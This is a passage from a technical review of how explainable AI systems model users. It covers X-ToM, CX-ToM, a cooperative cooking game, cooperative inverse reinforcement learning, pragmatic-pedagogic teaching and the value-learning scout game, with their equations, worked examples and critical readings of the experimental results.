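U-in-M is a user model. M-in-U is the user's model of the system, so X-ToM's estimate of it is second-order. Akula and colleagues present all three graphs as inputs for choosing an explanation, but the program that picks the bubbles receives only M, U-in-M, the current question and the dialogue history. It tailors its explanations to what the user has made out in the photograph and has no running estimate of what the user believes about the system.

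At the start of a game, U-in-M is empty. After each question, the system looks for the graph with the highest posterior probability:

P(U-in-M | history, question, task) ∝ P(question | history, U-in-M, task) × P(history | U-in-M, task) × P(U-in-M, task).

The last factor is a uniform prior, so all graphs start equally probable. The other two come from how often each question and each dialogue history occurred in many earlier games. Suppose players who can't see the left arm ask about it on 40% of their turns, and players who can see it ask on 5%. When a new player asks about the arm, the odds that they can't see it rise from 1:1 to 8:1.

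Inverse planning would derive those percentages from a model of how people pursue goals. X-ToM calculates them from counts, so it needs no Boltzmann rule and assumes only that people ask questions relevant to their task. But it needs a great many games, and the counts apply only to this game.

A learned policy then chooses the bubble's size and sharpness, the body part it shows, and how it relates to earlier bubbles, for example by adding detail or moving on to a new part. The policy also chooses which of the vision system's three detection methods to illustrate. The system can find a part from its own appearance (α), from the smaller parts that make it up (β), or from the larger part it belongs to (γ). It might recognise an upper body from an arm and a torso, or a right leg from the outline of the lower body.

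The policy is a neural network that Akula and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from the rewards. About 2,400 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk played the game with 1,000 photographs. After i bubbles the reward is

r = (1/i) exp(ss × cf × sf ÷ C), C = Σ 1/b,

where ss is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, cf is the player's confidence and sf their satisfaction, both from 1 to 5, and b measures how much each bubble reveals. Dividing by i favours short dialogues. Because ss can be negative, a player who is confidently wrong earns the system less than one who is wrong and unsure.

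The cost C is lower for bubbles that reveal more, although Akula and colleagues want to avoid revealing too much. A large bubble over the wrist also shows the elbow, so the user can't tell whether the system has really located the wrist. Yet the largest and sharpest bubble adds about 0.14 to the cost, while the smallest and blurriest adds about 0.34. Only the players' ratings of how relevant the bubbles were could steer the policy away from showing too much.

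In the test games, 48.7% of the bubbles showed a part the player had not yet seen, and another 26% added detail to earlier ones. More than half (55.3%) illustrated direct detection, while the rest used the surrounding context.

### What the user model adds

To measure the value of the user model, Akula and colleagues trained a second version, without the U-in-M graph, on Mechanical Turk. They also asked three graduate students to choose the best bubbles by hand.

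| Who chose the bubbles | Games | Success rate | Average number of bubbles | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ToM | 500 | 81.3% | 10.5 | 0.91 |
| X-ToM without the user model | 500 | 77.1% | 28 | 0.42 |
| Three students | 100 | 78.9% | 6 | 0.62 |

The two versions differ only in the user model, so this comparison tests its effect. The model, which estimates what the player has seen, cut the number of explanations by more than 60%. Success rates differed by only four points over 500 games per version, which could easily be chance. The students used only six bubbles, but their choices earned a lower reward than X-ToM's.

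The ablation measured only how well and how quickly people recognised a photograph, so it doesn't show whether the user model helps them understand the system.

### Justified trust

Akula and colleagues measured understanding separately. In a second phase, people saw new photographs, this time sharp, and predicted which body parts the system would detect in them and which it would miss. Justified positive trust (JPT) is the share of the system's successes that the user expects. Justified negative trust (JNT) is the share of its failures that the user expects. Formally,

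JPT = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_z |M-in-U(i, z, +) ∩ M(i, +)| ÷ |M(i, +)|,

where N is the number of games, i a game, z one of the three detection methods, and + marks the nodes that the system detects, or that the user thinks it will detect by method z. The symbol ∩ picks out what the two graphs have in common, and the vertical bars give the size of a graph. For JNT, a minus sign replaces the plus and marks the failures.

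For example, a system might use a single method to look for ten body parts, detecting eight and missing two. A user who correctly predicts six of the successes and one of the failures has a JPT of 75% and a JNT of 50%. A user who assumes that the system finds everything has a JPT of 100% and a JNT of zero, so a high JPT alone doesn't show that a user understands the system. Akula and colleagues also define reliance, the share of the whole graph that the user predicts correctly, but here the second user's reliance is 80% and the first user's is only 70%. When a system is usually right, JPT and JNT are more informative than reliance.

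They then recruited 120 people with no background in computer vision from a psychology department's subject pool and randomly divided them into three groups. One group used X-ToM, another saw only the system's answers, and the third saw the answers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a result. JPT, JNT and reliance were all significantly higher with X-ToM than in either other group (p < 0.01), and saliency maps did no better than answers alone. Akula and colleagues suggest that a map shows which parts of the image influenced the system's answer but not how the system reached it.

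That result strongly favors X-ToM over saliency maps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the user model. The X-ToM group had a dialogue, explanations of the α, β and γ methods, and bubbles chosen with a user model. The test covered exactly those three methods, which the other groups' materials didn't show. A fourth group, with X-ToM's bubbles but no user model, would have separated these effects.

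The X-ToM group rated its explanations as more useful, sufficient and detailed, but the groups didn't differ significantly in confidence, how understandable or accurate they found the explanations, or how fast they answered. In a follow-up with eight people, understanding took time to develop, and reliance improved significantly only after 2.5 sessions for direct detection and 4.5 sessions for the two methods that use context.

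### Choosing a contrast for the user

The successor system, *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021), replaced the And-Or vision program with an ordinary image classifier, the neural network VGG-16. VGG-16 has no nodes for arms or legs to show a user, so to explain it the researchers first had to extract recognisable concepts, such as stripes or wool, from its internal activity. After removing unclear concepts by hand, they were left with 57 across 80 kinds of object.

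The system explains a label with a set of concepts called a fault-line, the smallest set it would have to add to or remove from a picture to change the label to a given alternative. To change the label from goat to sheep, for example, it would add wool and remove the beard and horns. This is a contrastive explanation in Miller's sense, with the goat as the fact and the sheep as the foil.

With thousands of possible labels, nobody can look at every contrast, so the system uses its estimate of the user's understanding to pick one. Suppose the network labels a picture "woman". If the user trusts it to recognise people but doubts it can tell women from men, the useful contrast is with "man". If the user doubts it can recognise people at all, the better contrast is with "deer".

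The actual user model is much simpler than this example suggests. The policy tracks which labels have already come up in the dialogue and keeps little of the parse graph that recorded what a user had understood. Akula and colleagues trained the policy with 15 people, and they write that they are not trying to estimate the rich, changing state of a human mind.

The experiments compared fault-lines chosen by the policy with those chosen without it. People studied 25 pictures with explanations and then predicted the network's label for eight new ones. Akula and colleagues repeated the test with two other networks. They now used "justified trust" to mean a combined score of how well people predicted correct and incorrect labels.

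| Network | Users | People per group | Justified trust without the user model | With the user model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Non-experts | 12 | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| VGG-16 | Experts | 5 | 70.5% | 74.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Non-experts | 4 | 54.2% | 58.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Experts | 2 | 54.9% | 56.0% |
| PACNet | Non-experts | 4 | 53.8% | 54.8% |
| PACNet | Experts | 2 | 57.0% | 59.8% |

The user model helped in all six comparisons, but only by one to about four points, and the groups were tiny. For the 12 non-experts who studied VGG-16, three points amount to about three answers out of 96. The form of the explanation mattered far more. In the same pool, justified trust was 21.4% with no explanation and 51.0% with the best rival method, and fault-lines added another 18 points even when they weren't chosen for a particular user.

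### Deciding when to explain

In the cooking game by Gao and colleagues, the robot uses its two parse graphs to decide when to speak. The game resembles the video game *Overcooked*, with a person and a robot making apple juice in a virtual kitchen by slicing apples, putting three slices in a juicer and delivering the juice. A perfect player needs 62 actions.

The robot first makes a joint plan that assigns each sub-task to one of the partners so that the team finishes as early as possible, subject to constraints such as nobody holding two objects at once. The plan gives the robot its own parse graph, which includes what the robot expects the user to be doing.

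It then estimates the user's parse graph from how the user moves and from what it has already told them. For each candidate graph, the program generates paths that a person with that plan might take. It compares them with the user's actual path by a method that allows for differences in speed, which produces a difference score. The probability of the candidate at each time step is

P(graph now) = (1/Z) × e^(−diff/T) × λⁿ × P(graph before).

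Here diff is the difference score, and T sets how strongly that score affects the probability. n is the number of times the robot has explained this graph to the user, λ is a constant greater than one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The first exponential has the same form as the Boltzmann rule in inverse planning. The robot gives an explanation if the probability that the user's graph matches its own falls below a threshold.

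Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to Mara fetching the plate, as planned, and taking a lettuce. She walks towards the basket. Her path has a difference score of 2 from a path to the plate and 0.5 from a path to the lettuce, and T is 1. The probability that she is following the plan drops from 0.5 to 0.18. This is below the threshold of 0.3, so the robot speaks up.

The factor λⁿ builds in an assumption that users tend to accept what the robot tells them. If λ is 2 and Mara stands still after the explanation, so that her movements favour neither plan, the factor doubles the odds of the robot's plan at every time step. After three steps, the robot gives 64% probability to her going for the plate. Gao and colleagues intended λ to represent how much of an explanation the user retains. They set λ and T by hand, though they say a program could learn both from annotated data.

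When the robot speaks, it always explains everything, rather than using the graphs to choose what to say. It names both partners' current sub-tasks and actions and shows pictures of the kitchen before and after an action. Gao and colleagues chose this approach because they consider three reasons for a mismatch too hard to tell apart: the user may have a different goal, may be pursuing the right goal in the wrong way, or may not know what an action requires or does. They leave explanations that address a specific false belief to future work.

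The system also treats the robot's graph as correct. If Mara leaves the plates alone because they clatter and the baby is asleep, the robot detects that she has departed from the fastest plan and tells her to get a plate. If she still refuses, it adjusts its own plan and expects her to get the plate later, but it doesn't learn that she cares about quiet. *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration* (Gao, 2022) places this work before the scout game, in which the robots also learn the user's values.

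### Results of the cooking game

Gao and colleagues randomly assigned 29 people to three groups. The control group received no explanations. In the "heuristics" group, the robot gave an explanation whenever the user had done nothing for 9.3 seconds, a delay based on when people in an earlier trial had asked for help. In the "mind modeling" group, it gave one when the graphs diverged. The researchers excluded two people in the control group who got lost and never finished. That left 27 participants, seven in the control group and ten in each of the others. Each team made two orders of juice.

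| Measure | Overall test of the three groups | p |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the first order | F(2, 24) = 2.038 | .152 |
| Time for the second order | F(2, 24) = 0.425 | .658 |
| Perceived helpfulness of the robot | F(2, 24) = 4.663 | .019 |
| Perceived efficiency | F(2, 24) = 4.136 | .029 |

The groups did not differ significantly in speed on either order. Gao and colleagues call the first result marginally significant and report that the mind-modelling group finished the first order faster than the control group (p = .044), though not significantly faster than the heuristics group (p = .120). The .044 can't be right, because it is supposed to come from a Tukey test, which corrects for comparing several pairs of groups, and with an overall F of 2.038 no pair could reach a p-value below about .10 in that test. There was no sign of a difference on the second order, which they attribute to everyone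 having learned the task by then.

Leaving out the two lost players may have hidden a benefit, since it removed the worst results from the group without explanations. But the study had too few people to show whether the explanations saved time.

The evidence that the mind model improved people's views of the robot is stronger. Participants found the robot more helpful when it used the model than when it gave no explanations (p = .023) or explained after a pause (p < .01), and they also rated efficiency higher. Some of these pairwise p-values are also too small for a Tukey test, but the overall differences are significant.

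The mind-modelling and heuristics groups received the same kind of explanation and differed only in what triggered it, so comparing them mainly tests timing. People evidently preferred getting an explanation when they had gone off course over getting one when they had stopped moving. The study doesn't test whether a robot should explain different things to users who make different mistakes, which was the original reason for comparing the graphs node by node.

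Timing probably matters because explanations can also get in the way. Mara may well know what the robot is doing and just want to get on with making the salad. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), 14 people who worked with an artificial teammate without explanations scored 125 on average, and 24 who received explanations scored 114, though the difference was not significant (p = .136). Mental workload was about the same in both groups, so the paper suggests that the explanations disrupted the team's coordination.

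### Modelling how the user listens

A parse graph records what the user plans and believes, but the right explanation can also depend on how much attention they are paying. *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) uses two graphs to cover both. The system teaches the board game Quarto. One graph contains the facts of the game, each with an estimate of how well the user has understood it. Positive feedback raises the estimate and negative feedback lowers it.

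The other is a dynamic Bayesian network, a graphical model whose variables change over time and depend on their earlier values. It tracks the user's expertise, mental load, attentiveness and cooperativeness. The system infers these from the user's clicks and questions, how quickly they type and how much they delete. If an attentive, cooperative user says nothing after a sentence, the system treats it as probably understood. If the user seems distracted, the system also accounts for the chance that they missed the sentence altogether.

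Expertise affects how the system introduces a new fact. It can state the fact plainly or compare it with another game, such as chess. The system predicts how well the user will understand each version:

plain statement: ½ (1 + 0.5E/c), comparison: ½ (1 + E²/c),

where E is the estimated expertise, from 0 to 1, and c is the complexity of the fact. At an expertise of 0.8 and a complexity of 1, the comparison is ahead by 0.82 to 0.70. At an expertise of 0.3, the plain statement is slightly better, by 0.575 to 0.545. The crossover is at 0.5 for every level of complexity.

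Robrecht and colleagues tested the system only on simulated listeners, with 140 conversations for each. A listener programmed to give mostly positive feedback needed about 135 steps to get through the rules, while one that gave mostly negative feedback needed about 482. The explanations changed with the feedback, but the simulated listeners had no real understanding to check the system's estimates against, so the test can't show whether those estimates would be accurate for people.

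Estimating what a user believes about a real home is harder, because things move while the user isn't looking. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) estimates a teammate's beliefs about a changing household from what a robot observes, in simulation and on a physical robot. These beliefs about the surroundings correspond to the "objects" row in the salad table. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) proposes a general graph, with different types of links, for representing other minds. It defines three ways to fill in the graph, including reasoning backwards from behaviour and projecting one's own state onto the other agent, but leaves the exact functions to whoever builds a system.

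### Graphs without a user

Other researchers use graphs to explain an agent's behaviour without modelling the person who asks. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, a short paper for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, describes intention-aware policy graphs. A program watches an agent and counts what it does in each situation. Each node is a state of the world, and each link gives the probability that the agent takes a certain action there and ends up in a certain next state:

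P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a).

A person then proposes desires that the agent might have, each defined as performing a particular action in a particular set of states. For a car, one desire might be to stop at a stop sign. The agent's intention to fulfil a desire is the total probability, over all paths from its current state, that it will do so. If a car brakes suddenly as another vehicle cuts in, the explanation might be that it had a high intention to avoid collisions and that braking served this intention.

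This measure doesn't separate the agent's choices from the limits of its environment. Suppose Mara's robot is in the hall and cleans the bedroom 30% of the time. The door may always be open and the robot may choose to go in only 30% of the time, or the robot may always try to go in but find the door open only 30% of the time. Its intention is 0.3 in both cases. Montese therefore adds a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it made every choice to fulfil that desire. This would be 1 if the door is always open and 0.3 if it is open 30% of the time, so an explanation could include whether the robot rarely cleans the bedroom by choice or because the door is usually closed.

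That distinction would be useful to Mara, but the graph doesn't include her, so the robot would give the same explanation whether she thought the door was open, knew it was shut, or had shut it herself. Montese says that explanations should be relevant and understandable to the person receiving them, which requires some model of that person. Applying the method to Mara's behaviour wouldn't provide one, because the nodes are actual states of the world. A graph of her movements could record that she often opens the left cupboard, but not that she wrongly expects to find tea there.

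## Learning a user's values while explaining the system's own estimate

The robot in the cooking game treated its own plan as correct, even when the user departed from it. A robot that is still learning Mara's values can't assume its plan is correct when she disagrees, because she may be right. It has to use her reactions to correct its estimate of what she wants, and show her that estimate so she knows what to correct.

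### A game in which only the human knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the learning part of this problem its standard form. One of the two faults it addresses in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is that a robot that infers a person's reward function and adopts it as its own will try to get coffee for itself in the morning, when it should try to get coffee for the person. Giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward easily fixes this.

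The other fault, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts efficiently, as if no robot were watching. But making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make one, because a good teacher would also show it where the spare coffee is.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot therefore play a game with one shared reward function,

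R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot knows only how probable each θ is at the start. On every turn both act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. No rule tells the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both have a reason to, since a robot that knows θ earns more for the two of them.

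An example from the paper shows why teaching differs from doing the task well. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and at the start the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects the person to choose this way would conclude from two staples that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the best solution, the person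 makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55), while someone working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who took the robot's learning into account also visited other rewarding places, and the robot then lost significantly less reward because of its errors about θ.

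Games in which two players hold different information are usually extremely hard to solve. Here θ is the only private information, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could turn the game into a partially observable Markov decision process for a single planner. They proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ. The number of actions the planner had to consider still grew exponentially with the number of possible reward parameters. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed an exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also works without assuming that the human is perfectly rational.

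These solutions give the human and the robot a matching pair of strategies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow the human's strategy.

### Teaching a robot that expects to be taught

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* replaces the prior agreement with a model of how people teach. The human in this model is pedagogic, which means that they choose actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. The robot is pragmatic, which means that it takes this into account when it interprets the actions. The human follows the Boltzmann rule, but the value of an action now depends on the robot's belief b:

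P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)).

The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ).

The value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and that interpretation depends on how valuable the action would be under each θ. The method therefore works backwards from the end of the task to find values of Q that satisfy both formulas at once.

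In the paper's example, a person wants tomato soup but the robot thinks they want salad. Salad, unlike soup, needs spinach. On the second turn, the person waits. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot assumes the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. It sees the same actions but doesn't work out that the person wants soup.

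In simulations with four recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic robot and its teacher cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. With an erratic teacher (β = 1), the rates fell to 29% and 24%. The simulated teachers taught in exactly the way the pragmatic robot assumed.

Real people might not use the same convention as the robot, because more than one can satisfy the two formulas. If Mara has a red and a blue button, the blue button could mean the blue cup or the red cup, as long as she and the robot expect the same meaning. People usually settle on the obvious convention, but the formulas don't require the robot to do the same.

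The model also assumes that the human can work out b, the robot's current belief, from its behaviour. Mara couldn't do this when she overestimated the robot's weight on quiet. An explanation could give her the knowledge of b that the model assumes.

### The scout game

Yuan and colleagues used a scout game in which robots learn a person's values while explaining themselves. Three scouts must cross an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles, from the bottom right corner to the top left. On the way they can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices that may be bombs, exploring tiles and collecting gold. The goals conflict, since a detour to collect gold takes time.

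The player commands the scouts and sees four weights, one for each goal, that add up to 100%. The scouts don't see these weights and start with an estimate of 25% for each goal. The researchers used seven sets of weights. Four had one dominant goal, two had two equally important goals, and one gave weight to every goal except gold.

In each round, each of the three scouts proposes a route, which the commander accepts or rejects. A scout follows an accepted route as far as it can. After a rejection, it makes a new plan with the updated weights and carries it out without asking again. If it asked again, the commander could keep rejecting routes until the right one came up, and the scouts would never have to learn the weights.

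### Learning from a yes or a no

The scouts score a plan by multiplying each goal's weight by how far the plan advances that goal and adding up the results. The score is w·f, where w stands for the weights and f for the plan's effects on the goals. Since much of the map is hidden, the scouts average over several guesses about what it contains.

They assume that the commander judges each proposal separately and prefers those that serve the right goals:

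P(accept) = exp(β₁ w·f(with)) ÷ [exp(β₁ w·f(with)) + exp(β₁ w·f(without))].

Here f(with) describes the plans that include the proposed route, and f(without) describes the plans that omit it. This is the Boltzmann rule for a choice between two options. Yuan and colleagues call the ability to infer values from such choices level-1 theory of mind.

After the commander answers, the scouts adjust the weights to make that answer more probable:

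new w = w + η g, where g = β₁ × [f(chosen) − f(expected)].

f(chosen) is f(with) after an acceptance and f(without) after a rejection. f(expected) is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each answer was under the old weights. The step size η sets how fast the weights change. With three proposals the scouts add up the three values of g, and they then make sure that the weights stay positive and add up to one.

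Mara's robot could use the same rule to learn how she ranks quiet and speed. Suppose its weights are (0.5, 0.5), β₁ is 1 and η is 0.2. It proposes sweeping, which serves only quiet, so f(with) is (1, 0). The alternative is vacuuming, which serves only speed, so f(without) is (0, 1). Both plans score 0.5, so the robot estimates a 50% chance that she will accept, and f(expected) is (0.5, 0.5).

She accepts. The difference between what she chose and what the robot expected is (1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying by 0.2 gives (0.1, −0.1), and the new weights are (0.6, 0.4). A rejection would have given (0.4, 0.6). If she accepts the same proposal again the next day, the weights become about (0.69, 0.31). This step is slightly smaller because the robot now assigns a higher probability to acceptance than to rejection.

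### Learning from the answers the user did not give

People also convey something by what they leave out. Yuan and colleagues give the example of someone who says they like warm coffee. Hot coffee is warm too, but a listener concludes the person doesn't want it hot, because they would have said "hot" if they did.

The commander has eight possible answers to three proposals, and choosing one means passing over seven. The scouts therefore also assume that the commander is trying to teach them. They suppose that the commander knows how the level-1 rule works and tends to choose the answer that brings the weights closest to the true ones, w\*:

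P(answer) ∝ exp(−β₂ × ‖w + η g(answer) − w\*‖²).

The double bars measure the distance between the weights after the update and the true weights. Yuan and colleagues call this level-2 theory of mind, because the robots now model what the user thinks about them. It adds a term to the update:

new w = w + η g(answer) + 2β₂η² × [g(answer) − average g].

The average covers all the answers the commander could have given, each counted in proportion to its probability in the previous formula. The new term moves the weights further in the direction that distinguishes the actual answer from the others.

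Mara's only other possible answer was no, which would have moved the weights to (0.4, 0.6). If β₂ is 1, the level-2 term is about (0.04, −0.04), and her yes moves the weights to (0.64, 0.36) instead of (0.6, 0.4). With a single proposal, the level-2 term only lengthens the step, but with three proposals it can also change the balance between the goals.

The scouts don't know w\*, so they can't calculate this exactly and use the result of the level-1 update instead. Judged against that result, the commander's answer always counts as the most helpful one available, so the scouts treat every user as a good teacher, even one who clicks carelessly.

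The formula also starts from the scouts' actual weights, so it assumes the commander knows them. It does not account for a user who misreads the robots, as Mara did in two of the three rows of the table.

### Whether people teach

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching. A literal robot might learn too little from someone who is, and a pedagogic robot might read too much into the actions of someone who isn't. In games with a shared reward, they proved this order, from best to worst:

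1. a pedagogic robot with a pedagogic human
2. a literal robot with a pedagogic human
3. a literal robot with a literal human
4. a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

The proof compares four pairs of human and robot. A pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human, so this pair does at least as well as a pedagogic human with a literal robot. A human who teaches a literal robot does so because it helps, so that pair does at least as well as a literal human with a literal robot. A literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human, so that pair does at least as well as a literal human with a pedagogic robot. A robot that mistakes a pedagogic human for a literal one therefore does at least as well as a robot that makes the opposite mistake.

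They then used data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. The participants moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them points. Some played only for their own points. Others knew that someone would watch them to learn which colours were safe, and many of these made detours across several safe colours or walked in loops over them.

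Milli and Dragan had a literal and a pedagogic robot guess the colours from these paths. The pedagogic robot should have done better with the people who were trying to teach, but it did slightly worse, though the difference was not significant.

Part of the reason is that people vary. The literal model described 30% of the people in the teaching group better than the pedagogic model did. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot still did better, with 90% accuracy, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions better didn't improve its guesses about the colours. Milli and Dragan suggest building simpler robots that are easier to teach.

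There is also evidence in favour of the scouts' approach. *Communicative Learning* (Yuan, 2022), a dissertation by the scout study's lead author, tested the learning method behind the scouts' level-2 update. With a cooperative teacher, a learner using this method converged within 2,000 steps, while a learner that ignored the teacher's intentions had made only limited progress on most tasks by then. However, Milli and Dragan's data show that real people may not teach in the way the learner expects, even when they try to.

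The scout experiment can't show whether the extra term in the level-2 update helped, because all the robots in it used that update. A comparison group whose robots used only the level-1 update would have shown this.

### Why the scouts propose their best plan

A learner that can ask questions usually asks the one it expects to be most informative. For the scout robots, this would mean proposing routes the commander seemed about equally likely to accept or reject. Yuan and colleagues decided against this approach because such proposals come from the plans the robots are least sure about. Following it would make the robots look unreliable and give the commander a wrong impression of the robots' values.

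The scouts propose whatever plan is best under their current weights. If all three routes ignore the suspicious devices and the commander's main goal is to investigate them, the commander can see what the scouts have got wrong and reject the routes. With each proposal, the scouts both ask for feedback and reveal part of their current estimate of the commander's values.

Mara's robot faces the same choice. If it already puts 70% on quiet, proposing to vacuum during the nap could still be a useful test of that estimate. But Mara would reasonably conclude that the robot doesn't care about the baby's sleep, and her next corrections would address a problem that doesn't exist.

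### Choosing the wording of an explanation

Some of the scouts also explained their proposals. A brief explanation gave a route's main benefit, for example that it was among the fastest 1% of the routes considered. A full explanation also gave the costs, such as less exploration and less gold, and showed how the scouts' weights were changing.

The content came from the planner and the current weights, and the program then chose a template for it. Templates differed, for example, in whether they included a counterfactual or mentioned a target. Some were shortened versions for things the scouts had already said. The idea for these came from studies of chimpanzees, in which a raised arm that once came before a playful blow gradually becomes an invitation to play.

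The program chose a template using a hidden Markov model, which describes a state that changes from step to step and can't be observed directly, but produces observable signals. Here the hidden state was the kind of explanation the user currently found useful, and the signal was the satisfaction rating the user gave after each round. If Mara gave low ratings to long explanations of the cleaning plan, the robot would move towards shorter ones.

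This is a kind of tailoring, since a user model determines the form of the explanation. But the model tracks what the user likes, so a user could be very satisfied with an explanation and still be wrong about the robots' weights.

### Results of the scout game

Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned students to see the robots' proposals alone, with brief explanations, or with full explanations. The robots learned and planned the same way in all three groups. The analysis covers 135 people, 45 in each group.

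The main measure is Kendall's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the four goals. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| | Proposals only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the robots' estimates with the true values | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Did users' estimates of the robots' values improve during the game? | No (p = .776) | Yes (p = .002) | Yes (p = .007) |
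| Average rounds of feedback | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

Four goals make six pairs. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.2 means the robots ordered 3.6 of the six pairs correctly on average, and 0.5 means 4.5. Guessing would get three right. The explanations therefore helped the robots order about one more pair correctly. The effect was clear and already significant a quarter of the way through the game (p < .001), but the robots' rankings were still far from perfect.

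The measure also doesn't account for the sizes of the weights. A robot that gave Mara's three goals 36%, 33% and 31% would get a perfect score against her true weights of 70%, 20% and 10%.

Users also had to estimate the scouts' weights, which they did by setting four sliders every second round. Those who saw only proposals were no better at this by the end. The scouts had proposed their best plans partly to show users what the scouts valued, but the plans alone evidently didn't make this clear. This supports the premise that behaviour doesn't reveal what a system assumes.

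Throughout the second half of the game, users who got full explanations judged the robots' values more accurately than those who got brief ones. But their robots didn't learn significantly more, and these users spent about ten minutes longer playing. Yuan and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The game may have left users with too little attention to use the details. Or, with only eight possible answers in a round, users may have been able to pick the best one without understanding the robots well.

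The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the robot scouts. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached their destination, so people may have trusted them with or without an explanation.

After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers removed 13 others whose alignment scores were unusually high or low. Seven had received full explanations, four had received proposals only, and two had received brief explanations. This calls for some caution, because removing people based on their scores on the main measure can make differences between groups look clearer than they are.

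### What the explanations contributed

Yuan and colleagues conclude that explanations help users understand the robots' current estimate, and that users then give better feedback. The timing only partly supports this, because the robots were already learning better from users who received explanations before the groups differed significantly in how well they understood that estimate.

A simpler account is that the explanations helped people judge the routes. A brief explanation shows whether a route is good for saving time or for finding gold, which a coloured line on a map doesn't. In Mara's flat, a label such as "quiet but slow" on a cleaning plan would help her decide whether to accept it, even if she didn't know how the robot weighs quiet against speed.

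The experiment gives even less evidence on whether the explanations have to fit the user. Every explanation in the game came from the program that adapted to satisfaction ratings. No group received the same information in a fixed wording, so nobody can tell how much the adaptation contributed. Akula and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested X-ToM without its user model.

The sliders also directly recorded what each user believed about the robots, but the researchers used this only to score the experiment and never gave it to the robots. If a commander set the slider for gold to 60% when the scouts' weight was 10%, the scouts could have explained that they gave gold little weight, but they continued as if the commander knew. The study therefore gives good evidence that a robot learning someone's values should explain itself, but little evidence that it has to tailor its explanations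 to the user.

### Naming what the robot is unsure about

Later work has tried other ways to get useful feedback. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, use a language model to learn household preferences from people's instructions and everyday adjustments, including ones not meant to teach the robot anything. For example, if Mara moved the vacuum cleaner away from the nursery door, this could count as feedback.

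A robot can also ask for help with a particular goal. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

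Their method gives each feature of the task its own β, which represents how much attention the person paid to it:

P(demonstration) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ).

φᵢ is the value of feature i over the whole movement, such as the distance to the laptop, and θᵢ is how much the person cares about it. If βᵢ is close to zero, every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well. To find such features, the robot looks at how much each one varies between demonstrations. People who attend to a feature tend to keep it steady, so a large variation suggests that they didn't attend to it. The robot then names the feature, for example with "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.

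The explanation is tailored because its content depends on an estimate of what the user paid attention to. In simulation, robots that chose the feature this way generally learned better than robots that asked about random features. The scout study lacks this comparison between fitted and unfitted content. However, the people in the simulation always attended to exactly the features the robot named.

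Merker and colleagues also tested 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot perform the task as it had learned it, and after hearing which feature it was unsure about. The researchers chose the feature in advance and always named the right one, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify it on its own.

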